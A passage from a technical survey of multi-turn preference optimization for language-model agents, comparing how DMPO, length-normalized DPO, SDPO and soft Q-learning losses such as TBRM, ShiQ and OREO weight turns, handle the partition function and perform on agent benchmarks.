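The total grows with length, towards a limit of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, whereas both totals would be 1 if DMPO averaged the log-ratios. DMPO averages the rewards instead, and the formula for each reward contains the log-ratios of all earlier turns, so early turns count many times and get more weight.

Changing γ does not turn DMPO into trajectory-level DPO. As γ approaches one, φ(t, T) approaches (T − t)/T, so the weights in a three-turn trajectory approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3. As γ approaches zero, the weight of every turn after the first approaches zero.

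### Where the weights are exact

Suppose that the environment is deterministic and every trajectory has the same number of turns. The weight βφ(t, T) then depends only on the turn number, which the history state determines. It acts as a penalty coefficient that is a fixed function of the state, and with such a coefficient the value terms telescope. The loss is therefore exact for the objective

maximize E[ [(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T)] Σ_t γ^t r_t − β Σ_t φ(t, T) KL_t ].

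This is DMPO's own objective. If the occupancy measure stops after T turns and its weights are rescaled to sum to one, its KL divergence from the reference policy's occupancy measure equals Σ_t φ(t, T) E[KL_t], by the same counting that produced φ. (This argument is not from a source.) So when trajectories have equal lengths, Shi and colleagues' loss is correct even though they derive it from an infeasible optimum, because the state-dependent terms missing from their formula for the optimum would have cancelled anyway.

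When trajectories differ in length, the loss is close to exact if γ^T is small, because φ(t, T) is then close to γ^t. γ^T varies with the task. At γ = 0.9, it is between 0.22 and 0.60 for expert runs of average length in Song and colleagues' three datasets, which is too large to ignore. At γ = 0.5, it is 0.03 even for the shortest of these.

When γ^T is not small, the same turn has different weights in trajectories of different lengths. Suppose a three-turn run and a six-turn run share their first two turns and then diverge. In trajectory-level DPO, the log-ratios of the shared turns cancel. In DMPO, turn 1 has a weight of 0.63 in the shorter run and 0.79 in the longer one, which leaves 0.16 ℓ_1 in the comparison. Training then makes the action at turn 1 more probable if the longer run won and less probable if it lost, even though both runs took that action.

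The optimum also shifts. In another invented task, the first message is fixed, and at turn 1 the reference policy chooses evenly among three options. The first succeeds at once and earns 1, the second fails at once and earns 0, and the third fails after one more fixed message and also earns 0. At γ = 0.9, turn 1 has weight φ = 0.474 in the two-turn runs and 0.631 in the three-turn run. With β = 1 and labels that follow the final reward, the loss is lowest when φℓ = R − c for every run, so each option has probability ⅓ exp((R − c)/φ). These probabilities sum to one at c ≈ 0.599, where they are 0.777, 0.094 and 0.129. The slower failure is over a third more likely than the quick one, although they earn the same reward and trajectory-level DPO would make them equally likely.

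### Averaging over turns or tokens

Length-normalized DPO divides the summed log-ratio of each reply or trajectory by its length |y|, usually counted in tokens, so the score is (β/|y|) Σ_t ℓ_t. The weights on each side of the comparison then sum to β, regardless of length.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made an influential argument for averaging in *SimPO*, a method without a reference policy. They score a reply by β times its average log-probability per token and train the model to score the preferred reply above the rejected one by a fixed margin. If they summed the log-probabilities instead, each extra token would lower the score. A long preferred reply would then start with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training would have to inflate the long reply's probability to compensate. When they removed the division by length, their models wrote longer and worse text.

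This problem affects DPO less, because the reference policy also gives long replies a low probability and the loss depends only on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Meng and colleagues also tried length normalization in DPO, but it did not help consistently. They also argue that training should use average log-likelihood because generation roughly follows it. After DPO training, only about half of the preferred replies in their training pairs had a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected ones.

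Neither argument involves a normalizer that fails to cancel. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the reference-free part of SimPO from an objective that rewards entropy instead of penalizing departure from a reference. The partition function cancels without any division by length, and they describe length normalization as a "post-hoc" modification in both SimPO and DPO. They need it with the entropy reward because a model can increase that reward just by writing more. A KL penalty creates no such incentive, since extra text can only increase the penalty or leave it unchanged.

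DMPO divides by length so that the partition terms cancel between trajectories of different lengths. With single replies, DPO's term β log Z(x) is the same for both replies and already cancels. Dividing the reward formula by |y| turns this term into β log Z(x)/|y|, which no longer cancels when the replies differ in length.

Length-normalized DPO is nonetheless widely used. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, adopts it with β = 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies it to six open models, five of them with β = 5. That paper also calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", although the original objective has no length normalization.

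These values of β look large only because the loss divides them by the token count. With β = 5, the coefficient for a 50-token reply is the same as in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, and for a 500-token reply it is the same as with β = 0.01. The model can therefore move much further from the reference policy on long replies than on short ones.

### The policy that averaging fits

The effect on the optimum can be worked out exactly for a deterministic environment. (The derivation that follows is not from a source.) Write L for a trajectory's length and suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with return R. With unlimited data, the averaged loss is lowest when

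(β/L) log[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)] = R(τ) − c

for every trajectory from a prompt, with the same constant c. Solving for the policy gives

π(τ) = π_ref(τ) exp(L(τ) (R(τ) − c)/β),

where c takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. A trajectory that scores above c has its lead multiplied by its length, and one that scores below c has its shortfall multiplied in the same way.

In the small task from the first section, with β = 1, the condition for c is

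½ e^(−c) + ¼ e^(−2c) + ¼ e^(2(1−c)) = 1,

and its solution is c ≈ 0.542. The table compares the resulting policy with the KL-regularized optimum.

| Policy | A, then A | A, then B | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.350 |
| Averaged loss, β = 1 | 0.625 | 0.085 | 0.291 |
| Averaged loss, β = 2 | 0.438 | 0.161 | 0.401 |

The trajectories "A, then B" and "B" both earn 0, and the reference policy chooses "A, then B" half as often as "B". The KL-regularized optimum keeps this ratio for every β, because it scales the reference probabilities of trajectories with equal returns by the same factor. Under the averaged loss with β = 1, "A, then B" is 0.29 times as likely as "B", so the resulting policy is not optimal for the KL-regularized objective at any β.

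Part of the difference comes from scale. Dividing by two cuts the penalty on two-turn runs in half, so at turn two the model chooses A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. Doubling β in the averaged loss corrects that choice, but it also doubles the penalty on the one-turn run, so "B" stays at 0.401 instead of falling to 0.350. In expected reward minus the KL penalty (with β = 1), the policy trained with the doubled β scores 0.352, and the one trained with β = 1 scores 0.302. The optimum scores 0.357 and the reference policy 0.250. So averaging does little damage in this example if the developer tunes β.

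The fitted policy is optimal for a different objective. For any policy π,

E[L R] − c E[L] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π ‖ π_fit),

where π_fit is the policy above. The right side is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π_fit. Dividing by E[L] shows that π_fit maximizes

( E[L R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) / E[L],

and that c is the maximum. The ratio E[L R]/E[L] is a length-weighted average return. To estimate it, one would pick random turns from a large collection of runs and record the return of the run each turn came from. A long success therefore counts for more than a short success, and a long failure for more than a short failure.

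The result looks more sensible if judges compare average reward per turn. With R/L in place of R, the ratio becomes expected total reward, minus the penalty, divided by the expected number of turns. Averaging is then right for a developer who wants the highest net reward per turn, but not for one who wants the task done and doesn't care whether it takes three turns or six.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, give tokens different weights within a reply but keep the total weight equal to the number of tokens. When they made the weights sum to one instead, scores fell on two of three benchmarks, most sharply on Arena-Hard, from 52.1% to 44.6%. They similarly speculate that the normalized loss maximizes average reward per token at the expense of total reward. By the calculation above, this is accurate if the judge's score is a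 rate per token. If the judge scores the whole reply, the loss maximizes a length-weighted average of those scores.

A mistuned β is unlikely to explain the drop. The normalized version used a β of 2.0 instead of 0.005, but dividing by the reply length of about 360 tokens gives 0.0056 per token, which is close to the original value.

### Practical reasons to control length

*Limite 1B* justifies averaging the log-ratios by noting that when they are summed, "the margin grows with the number of tokens". This can happen during training, when the model has seen only a small part of the possible text, but it isn't a property of the optimum, where the sum equals the return minus V(s_0), divided by β, at any length. Suppose the preferred reply has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and an update raises every token's log-ratio by 0.01. The gap between the summed scores grows by 2, while the gap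 between the averages doesn't change. If people tend to prefer longer replies in the training data, the model can reduce its loss this way without learning what made the replies better.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of reply pairs. In the first kind, the rejected reply calls the wrong tool and has the same length as the preferred one. In the second, the replies differ in writing style, and the model could have separated preferred from rejected replies by length alone. The researchers normalize by length to prevent this.

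According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work found that DPO's implicit rewards correlate only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on replies the trained model writes itself. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length-normalized DPO with shorter replies, more stable training and less sensitivity to settings such as β. These are good reasons to normalize by length, but they concern learning from limited and biased data and do not show that the summed loss has the wrong optimum.

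A developer who wants shorter output can also penalize length explicitly in the objective. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts α per token from the reward that the policy maximizes. The preference labels still follow the original reward, so the paper adds α|y_w| − α|y_l| to the score difference inside the DPO loss. The normalizer cancels as before, and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − α|y|)/β).

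In the small task, a penalty of 0.2 per turn gives probabilities of 0.441, 0.162 and 0.397. It makes both two-turn runs less likely relative to "B" by the same factor. Averaging instead, with β = 1, makes the two-turn success more likely than in the ordinary optimum and the two-turn failure less likely. The explicit penalty has a clear meaning and a known optimum, but it may not remove the length dependence. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that in 11 of 12 settings with such a penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variance in implicit rewards on the model's own replies.

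### SDPO's objections to DMPO

Ma and colleagues make two objections to DMPO's preference model. The first is that it applies the discount twice, because the occupancy measure already contains γ^t. They argue that the rewards should therefore be summed without another γ^t. But the reward formula contains only the ratio of two occupancy measures, in which γ^t cancels, so the γ^t in the return is the only discount.

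Turn t also needs the weight γ^t for the multiplier terms α(s) − γα(s′) in Nika and colleagues' formula to telescope. With equal weights, (1 − γ)α(s) is left over at every state after the first.

Their second objection is that Shi and colleagues normalize by length without justifying it or explaining its effect. This one is correct, and the omission matters because the normalization changes which trajectory a judge is predicted to prefer. Suppose two runs each earn 1 at the first turn and nothing afterwards, but one ends after three turns and the other after six. Both have a discounted return of 1. With γ = 0.9, DMPO's normalized scores are 0.369 and 0.213, so under its preference model a judge is more likely to prefer the shorter run.

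### Segments of equal length

Ma and colleagues' SDPO avoids normalization by comparing segments of equal length. They train agents for SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals hold a conversation. GPT-4o finds a turn in a poor conversation where the agent could have done better. The agent then generates five new continuations from just before that turn, and the best resulting conversation becomes the preferred one if it scores higher than the original. From the preferred conversation, GPT-4o selects the segment starting at that turn that was responsible for the higher score. A segment of the same length from the original conversation becomes the rejected one.

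The segments have equal length, so each contains the same number of β log Z terms, and these cancel. Ma and colleagues then substitute for the occupancy ratios and give a loss in which every log-ratio has the same weight.

The substitution does not give that loss. The occupancy log-ratio at each message from the agent includes the log-ratios of all the agent's earlier messages. The log-ratios from before the segment cancel because both conversations share that history. Summing the rest over a segment of k messages gives the first message a weight of k, the second k − 1, and so on down to 1 for the last. The printed occupancy formula omits the current action, so its weights run from k − 1 to 0. Two messages therefore get weights of 2 and 1, or 1 and 0 with the printed formula, rather than 1 and 1.

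The soft Q-function derivation gives equal weights for complete trajectories. If a segment stops early, the value of the state where it ends remains as an extra term, and matching the number of turns doesn't make these values equal across segments. GPT-4o chooses the preferred segment because it improves the conversation, so that segment will often have the higher end value.

The small task shows the error this can cause. If we cut "A, then A" after its first turn and compare it with "B", using the label from the complete runs, the loss fits a gap of 1 between the first-turn log-ratios, so the model picks A with probability 0.731. The correct gap is the value at the cut, 0.620, which gives a probability of 0.650. A label that compared the prospects at the two cuts would suit this loss, but Ma and colleagues base their labels on the scores of finished conversations. Their method can still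 improve credit assignment by concentrating training on the messages that mattered, but this does not help with the normalizer.

They write that they have found no theoretical framework for aligning segments of unequal length. The telescoping sum is such a framework for complete runs in a deterministic environment.

### When the rejected segment was longer

Ma and colleagues tested whether equal length matters by training Llama 3.1 8B on segments of fixed sizes. The sizes include the other character's messages, so segments of 1, 3 and 5 messages contain one, two and three messages by the agent. The table gives the average goal score, from 0 to 10, when the agent talks to a copy of itself and when it talks to GPT-4o.

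| Rejected segment | Preferred segment | Goal, with a copy | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Rest of conversation | Rest of conversation | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| Length chosen by GPT-4o | Same length | 8.56 | 8.13 |

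When the rejected segment was longer, training collapsed and the models could not hold a normal conversation. When the preferred segment was longer, training worked, though less well than when both segments had length 3 or both had length 5. Ma and colleagues suggest that the uncancelled Z does less harm when the lengths are closer, and they take the results as support for their theory.

A leftover Z does not explain why only one direction fails. On their account, the leftover term is β(T_w − T_l) log Z, which has the same size for segment lengths of 1 and 3 as for 3 and 1 and differs only in sign. With rewards of zero or more, log Z cannot be negative, so when the rejected segment is longer, the correct gap between the log-ratios would be larger than the one the loss fits. Leaving out the term would make training widen the gap too little, which is the opposite of a collapse.

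An excess of negative gradient fits the pattern better. For each pair, the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred segment and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, all equally. Two rejected messages paired with one preferred message therefore produce more downward than upward pressure. Because a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit, the model can keep reducing its loss by making the rejected text less likely.

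Fixed segment sizes also create a shortcut. When every rejected segment has two of the agent's messages and every preferred segment has one, second messages occur in the loss only as bad examples, so the model can lower the loss on every pair by making any second message less probable. With segments of 5 and 3, the same applies to third messages. Training on the rest of each conversation offers no such shortcut if the longer side is sometimes the preferred one, which may be why it worked despite unequal lengths. Dividing by length would balance the total pressure on the two sides but would not remove the shortcut.

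In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) study how downward pressure on single replies can lead to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected reply less likely and probability moves to text outside the training data. They find that a few tokens account for much of the change. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a reply was typically around −10. The gradient of a token's log-probability has the token's probability in the denominator, so tokens that are already unlikely can dominate an update.

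Im and colleagues attribute displacement to neglect of the partition function, but they mean something different by this than Ma and colleagues do. They point out that a language model's probabilities always sum to one. In their account, displacement occurs because the DPO loss constrains only the difference between two replies and not their combined probability. They find that penalizing changes in the pair's combined, length-normalized probability reduces displacement. If training with this penalty succeeded on SDPO's longer rejected segments, with the unequal lengths left in place, a leftover Z could not have been the cause of the failure. Until someone runs such a test, excess negative gradient is the more plausible explanation but remains unproven.

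### Long failures in reinforcement learning

The same imbalance occurs in reinforcement learning without preference pairs. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) study GRPO in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*. GRPO samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those with better-than-average outcomes. In ALFWorld, the household tasks that Song and colleagues also used, successful agents stop early while failing ones often continue to the limit of 50 turns. In one example, a success took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and a failure took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. When the loss averages over all the tokens in both attempts, the failure gets 79.5% of the weight.

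Zhang and colleagues give each trajectory equal weight by averaging over its tokens first and then over trajectories. They also correct an error in the software, which averaged outcomes over turns and so counted a 50-turn failure as 50 failures. With both changes, success on ALFWorld rose from 73.4% to 82.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 74.2% to 81.2% for one with 3 billion. Equal weighting alone gave 76.6% and 77.3%. Correcting only the average outcome lowered success to 38.3% and 61.7%, so the two changes interact.

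Results were mixed on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, where successes and failures are closer in length. The success rate rose from 65.6% to 70.3% for the smaller model but fell from 64.8% to 57.0% for the larger. These figures come from single training runs. In two further runs per method, the two changes together again beat the baseline on ALFWorld with the larger model (86.3% to 70.3% on average) and on WebShop with the smaller one (58.2% to 47.3%).

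As with DPO, the gain does not mean the unnormalized sum was mathematically wrong. In the standard policy-gradient formula, the gradient of expected reward sums the contributions of all tokens in a trajectory without dividing by their number. A long failure has more influence because it contains more decisions that led to failure. Weighting trajectories equally departs from that gradient, but it seems to help when failures are so much longer than successes that they dominate the updates.

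Zhang and colleagues contrast their choice with AsyncWebRL, a system for training web agents that instead weights each trajectory in proportion to its length. This strengthens the negative gradient from long failures and so encourages the agent to finish quickly.

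## Soft Q-learning losses that estimate the value instead of cancelling it

DPO needs a second trajectory because V(s_1), the soft value at the prompt, is unknown, and subtracting one return from another removes it. A developer who has actual rewards, for example from a program that checks the final answer, can learn V(s_1) instead. With turns numbered from one again and no discounting, the soft Q-function derivation gave R(τ) = V(s_1) + β Σ_t ℓ_t for the optimal policy in a deterministic environment. The difference between the two sides is a Bellman residual:

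e(τ) = V(s_1) + β Σ_t ℓ_t − R(τ).

Training adjusts the policy and V(s_1) to minimize the average of e(τ)². Each e(τ)² is computed from a single trajectory of any length, so no constant has to cancel. In the small task, V(s_1) ≈ 0.357 and the optimal log-ratios of "A, then A" add up to 0.643. Together they equal the trajectory's return of 1, so the residual is zero, as it is for the other two trajectories.

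### One residual per trajectory

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, get V from the language model itself. Their method, TBRM, treats the logits as the soft Q-function divided by β, in the convention that includes log π_ref. The value is then

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(logit(s, a)).

Adding the same number to every logit at a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model's logits can also store a value for that state. Only the first state's value, V(s_1), enters the loss, because the later values cancel in a telescoping sum.

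For each update, TBRM samples one attempt per prompt from the current model and needs only the attempt's final reward and the reference policy's probabilities for its tokens. Unlike PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, TBRM has no separate value network and doesn't limit how much each update can change the policy.

Yuan and colleagues prove a guarantee for N recorded trajectories of H tokens, collected by any policy μ. With high probability, the trained policy's reward minus KL penalty falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

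√( H C (β²ε + H²d/N) ),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the gap between the final loss and the lowest possible one, and d is the dimension of the parameter space. C measures coverage. It equals one plus the largest χ² divergence, at any step, between the occupancy measure of a policy the model can represent and that of μ. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that some parameter setting reproduces the optimal soft Q-function exactly, and that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters.

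They emphasize that C compares occupancies one step at a time, whereas a product of probability ratios over the whole trajectory could grow exponentially with its length. This distinction makes no difference when states are transcripts, because the last state-action pair contains the whole trajectory. Suppose μ chooses between two options with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the model can represent a policy that always takes the first. Then C is at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024. (This example is not from a source.) The guarantee is therefore weak for long runs unless the data come from a policy close to the ones being compared.

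The experiments used mathematics problems, with no replies from users or tools. The table gives the average percent accuracy on six benchmarks. GRPO needs several attempts per prompt, so the researchers compared GRPO with four attempts to a version of TBRM that also used four.

| Method | Attempts per prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 23.8 | 25.8 |
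| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With one attempt per prompt, TBRM also used a third less GPU memory than PPO. These results show that the loss works as a training method, but they hardly test its predicted optimum. With the β of 0.002 used in training, and if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy would divide the odds of a wrong answer against a right one by e^500, which no practical training run would reach.

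### Subtracting two residuals gives the DPO margin

For two trajectories from the same prompt,

e(τ_w) − e(τ_l) = [β Σ_t ℓ_t(τ_w) − β Σ_t ℓ_t(τ_l)] − [R(τ_w) − R(τ_l)].

V(s_1) cancels, and the first bracket is the margin inside the trajectory-level DPO loss. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe paired methods as optimizing the difference between two residuals. If the returns are known, one can minimize the square of this difference, as contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) does. DPO only has labels for which return is higher, so it fits those instead.

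When V(s_1) can take any value for each prompt, estimating it and cancelling it minimize the same loss with unlimited data, up to a factor of two. (This claim and its derivation are not from a source.) For a given policy, the best V(s_1) is the average of R − β Σ_t ℓ_t over the prompt's trajectories, and the remaining loss is the variance of that quantity. Cancelling V(s_1) instead gives the average squared difference in that quantity between two independent trajectories, which is twice the variance.

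When each prompt has only one trajectory, a paired loss can't be computed because there is no second trajectory to compare with the first. The single-trajectory loss can still be computed, but a freely adjustable V(s_1) could bring it to zero without changing the policy. TBRM avoids this only to the extent that the network learns values that generalize across prompts, or that the same prompt appears again later in training.

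### A residual at every step

The same formula holds from any later state to the end of the run, which gives a residual for each step t:

e_t = V(s_t) + β Σ_{k≥t} ℓ_k − Σ_{k≥t} r_k.

One can also use the single-step residual V(s_t) + βℓ_t − r_t − V(s_{t+1}). In a deterministic environment, the optimal policy makes all these residuals zero, so adding them to the loss does not change the optimum. They require the method to estimate the value of unfinished runs, which should help it identify the steps that mattered.

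Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, train a separate value network alongside the language model. Their method, DQO, combines the single-step residual at each token with residuals that span more steps, in a mixture controlled by a parameter λ. At λ = 1, every residual extends to the end of the response. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%.

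*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents OREO, which also has a separate value network and uses e_t at every token. OREO leaves the environment's observations out of the log-ratios, as in the extension from tokens to turns derived earlier.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, use e_t at every token too, but get V from the logits, like TBRM. They point out a problem with starting from the reference policy. Its logits imply some value at each state, but nothing in its earlier training made those values consistent with one another. The loss would then be positive even if every reward were zero, and training would change a policy that was already optimal. ShiQ therefore subtracts the reference policy's value:

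V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(logit_θ(s, a)) − β log Σ_a exp(logit_ref(s, a)).

This is zero at the start of training. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the reward in the single-turn chat experiments. A version with single-step residuals also did poorly there, because a reward at the end of a reply travels back only about one token per update.

It is unclear how much the residuals after the first one help when the only reward comes at the end. Wang and colleagues tried a version of OREO whose policy loss had only the first residual, e_1, and it did worse on mathematics than the version with a residual at every token. Clavier and colleagues made the same change to ShiQ, and it performed about as well as the original on chat data.

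The evidence for DQO comes only from single-turn math problems. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B model already fine-tuned on long solutions solved 74.2% of MATH problems after DQO training, compared with 68.2% after DPO and 71.4% after fine-tuning on correct attempts. Gemma solved 24.9% with DQO and 23.2% with DPO. Adding estimated rewards for intermediate steps to DQO raised Gemma's accuracy by only 0.3 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K.

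### Results over several turns

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on ALFWorld's household tasks, starting from MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model. The agent had 40 steps to finish each task. The table shows success rates in percent for rooms like those in training and for new rooms.

| Training | Familiar rooms (140 tasks) | New rooms (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert runs | 62.9 | 67.2 |
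| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 80.7 | 79.1 |

OREO completed 13 more tasks than DPO in new rooms and 23 more in familiar ones. In familiar rooms, however, it completed only two more than fine-tuning on successful attempts, a much simpler method. After training, the agent succeeded more often when it sampled five actions at each step and took the one with the highest value as estimated by the value network.

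The multi-turn test of ShiQ used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls functions over several turns and a program checks the resulting state. Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 160 examples and tested it on 40. ShiQ earned more reward than trajectory-level DPO and a multi-turn version of CoPG. But ShiQ used the reward for each turn, while the other two used only totals or rankings for whole runs. With only 40 test examples, the comparison can't separate the benefit of this extra information from the benefit of estimating V.

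More recent single-turn results show that estimating values doesn't reliably beat DPO. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi et al., 2025) compared DPO with an offline version of A\*-PO, which also estimates the optimal value and fits rewards by regression. On seven mathematics benchmarks, A\*-PO averaged 44.8% and DPO 47.9% with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, A\*-PO averaged 46.0% and DPO 45.6%, and with Llama 3.2 3B their scores were almost identical.

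### Random replies

For a single decision, squared regression removes the bias that luck causes in the preference loss. In the sales task, it fits V + ℓ to the mean returns of 6 and 5.5, which gives V ≈ 5.781 and the optimal probability of 0.378 for the bold offer. The preference loss gives 0.541. Squaring the difference between two residuals also gives the optimal probability, because the difference in return averages −0.5.

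Regression also avoids the problem that Knox and colleagues found with noise-free labels. Clavier and colleagues simulated a choice among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and always labelled the option with the higher reward as preferred. ShiQ and CoPG, which were trained on the rewards, converged to the optimal policy, but DPO did not, because noise-free labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

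With several turns, luck can bias the squared loss as well. The model chooses its later actions after seeing the reply, so their log-ratios can absorb some of the luck. Suppose the model's opening message is fixed and the customer is then in a good or a bad mood, with equal probability. The run earns 1 after a good mood and 0 after a bad one, whichever of two closing messages the model sends. The reference policy chooses evenly between them and β = 1, so the optimal policy does the same. But suppose the recorded data contain the first closing message 90% of the time. The whole-trajectory loss is then lowest when the model sends that message with probability 0.61 after a good mood and 0.26 after a bad one. It credits the message for the customer's good mood and blames it for the bad one. (This example and the next two derivations are not from a source.)

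The bias disappears if the trajectories come from the current model. The gradient of ½e² is e∇e, which has one part for the log-ratios and one for V(s_1). Averaged over these trajectories, the first part equals −β times the gradient of the KL-penalized expected reward. This is the ordinary policy gradient, which is correct for random replies, and V(s_1) only reduces its noise. The second part averages to zero once V(s_1) equals the average of R − β Σ_t ℓ_t. TBRM was trained on trajectories from the current model, so its loss could suit random environments better than its theory, which assumes deterministic ones, suggests.

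Single-step residuals have a different difficulty, the double-sampling problem. The correct residual contains the average value of the next state:

V(s_t) + βℓ_t − r_t − E[V(s_{t+1})].

A recorded run contains only one reply, so a simple implementation uses the observed V(s_{t+1}) instead of the average. The expected square of the resulting residual is the correct square plus the variance of V(s_{t+1}). Training can reduce that variance by giving good and bad replies values that are too close together.

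In the sales task, the customer's answer to a bold offer leads to a state worth 10 or 0. Minimizing the single-step squares at both turns gives these states values of 7.75 and 2.75. The expected value is still 5.5, so the model still chooses the right offer. But if it had more choices to make after the answer, the wrong values could distort its log-ratios for those choices.

An unbiased estimate of the correct square requires two independent replies to the same message. Multiplying the two residuals, instead of squaring one, removes the variance term on average. A simulator can provide the second reply, but a recorded customer conversation contains only one. Ji and colleagues suggest in a footnote that samples can stand in for random transitions. This is safe for averages, but not for a square in which the next state's value is being trained.

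Holding the next state's value fixed during each update also avoids the problem. Minimizing the squared loss then fits the average of those values without shrinking the differences between them. The usual implementation keeps an older copy of the network for this purpose. Clavier and colleagues rejected that option because a third large model would take too much memory. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) uses value estimates for each reasoning step and recomputes them with the latest model at every iteration.

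OREO contains a similar safeguard, although Wang and colleagues added it to give every step the same gradient scale. The policy loss for step t updates only ℓ_t and treats the later log-ratios as constants. V(s_t) already includes the effect of chance before step t. The effect of chance from step t onward averages zero for any given state and action, so it does not bias ℓ_t. The optimal policy and values are therefore a fixed point of these updates even with random replies and old data, apart from the effect of the extra KL penalty OREO adds for stability. ShiQ's loss also updates all the later log-ratios, and Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that it would be biased if transitions were random.

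None of the experiments with these four methods varied the randomness of replies, so the predicted differences remain untested.

### What these methods require

These losses need a numerical reward for each run, and differences between rewards must be meaningful relative to β. A test suite or answer checker can supply these rewards. If the only data are people's choices between conversations, the developer first has to fit a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid. Clavier and colleagues write that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model, "a condition rarely met in practice", and that the KL penalty is their only safeguard against exploiting its errors.

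A separate value network, as in DQO and OREO, also has to be trained and kept in memory, but it may be more accurate than the policy's implicit values. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a wrong arithmetic step lowered the value network's estimate from 0.816 to 0.385, while the log-ratios changed much less. TBRM and ShiQ avoid the extra memory use but rely on a single set of logits for both the policy and its values.

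The data must also cover the actions that the trained policy might take. The uniqueness theorem for ShiQ assumes that the dataset includes every trajectory the reference policy could produce, which is impossible for long conversations. Ji and colleagues give more weight to recorded runs that the current model is likely to produce. In principle, these weights should not affect the optimum in a deterministic environment, where every residual can reach zero, but removing them from the policy loss lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to below 59%.

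Coverage is harder to achieve over several turns, because each reply leads to a new set of histories. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds simulated conversations to the recorded ones before fitting Q-functions. Verma, Tec and colleagues warn that poor simulations can make the result worse, so they learn a weight for each conversation from its effect on a held-out set of real tasks. The learned weights worked better than equal weights. However, concentrating the weight on a few good conversations reduces the effective amount of data, and simulated tasks may differ from real ones.

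## What the experiments show

Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with the summed loss on the three agent tasks that Song and colleagues had used for ETO: shopping on WebShop, science experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld. DMPO scored slightly higher in most tests. The reason for the gains is less clear, because DMPO both reweights every turn and treats the normalizer differently.

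### DMPO against the summed loss

In every pair, the preferred trajectory comes from an expert and the rejected one from the fine-tuned model, which Shi and colleagues ran on the training tasks. The model tended to produce runs with repeated actions or meaningless words. The researchers used these runs as the rejected trajectories in the "noisy" setting, but discarded them in the "clean" setting and used the model's remaining runs instead.

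The experiments involved training Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and each result is an average over three random seeds. The DMPO runs covered nine values of β, from 0.1 to 0.9, and ten values of γ, from 0.1 to 0.99. The table gives the average final reward in the noisy setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unseen" test tasks differ in kind from the training tasks.

| Test set | Tasks | Llama, DPO | Llama, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
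|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 194 | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 241 | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 140 | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 134 | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

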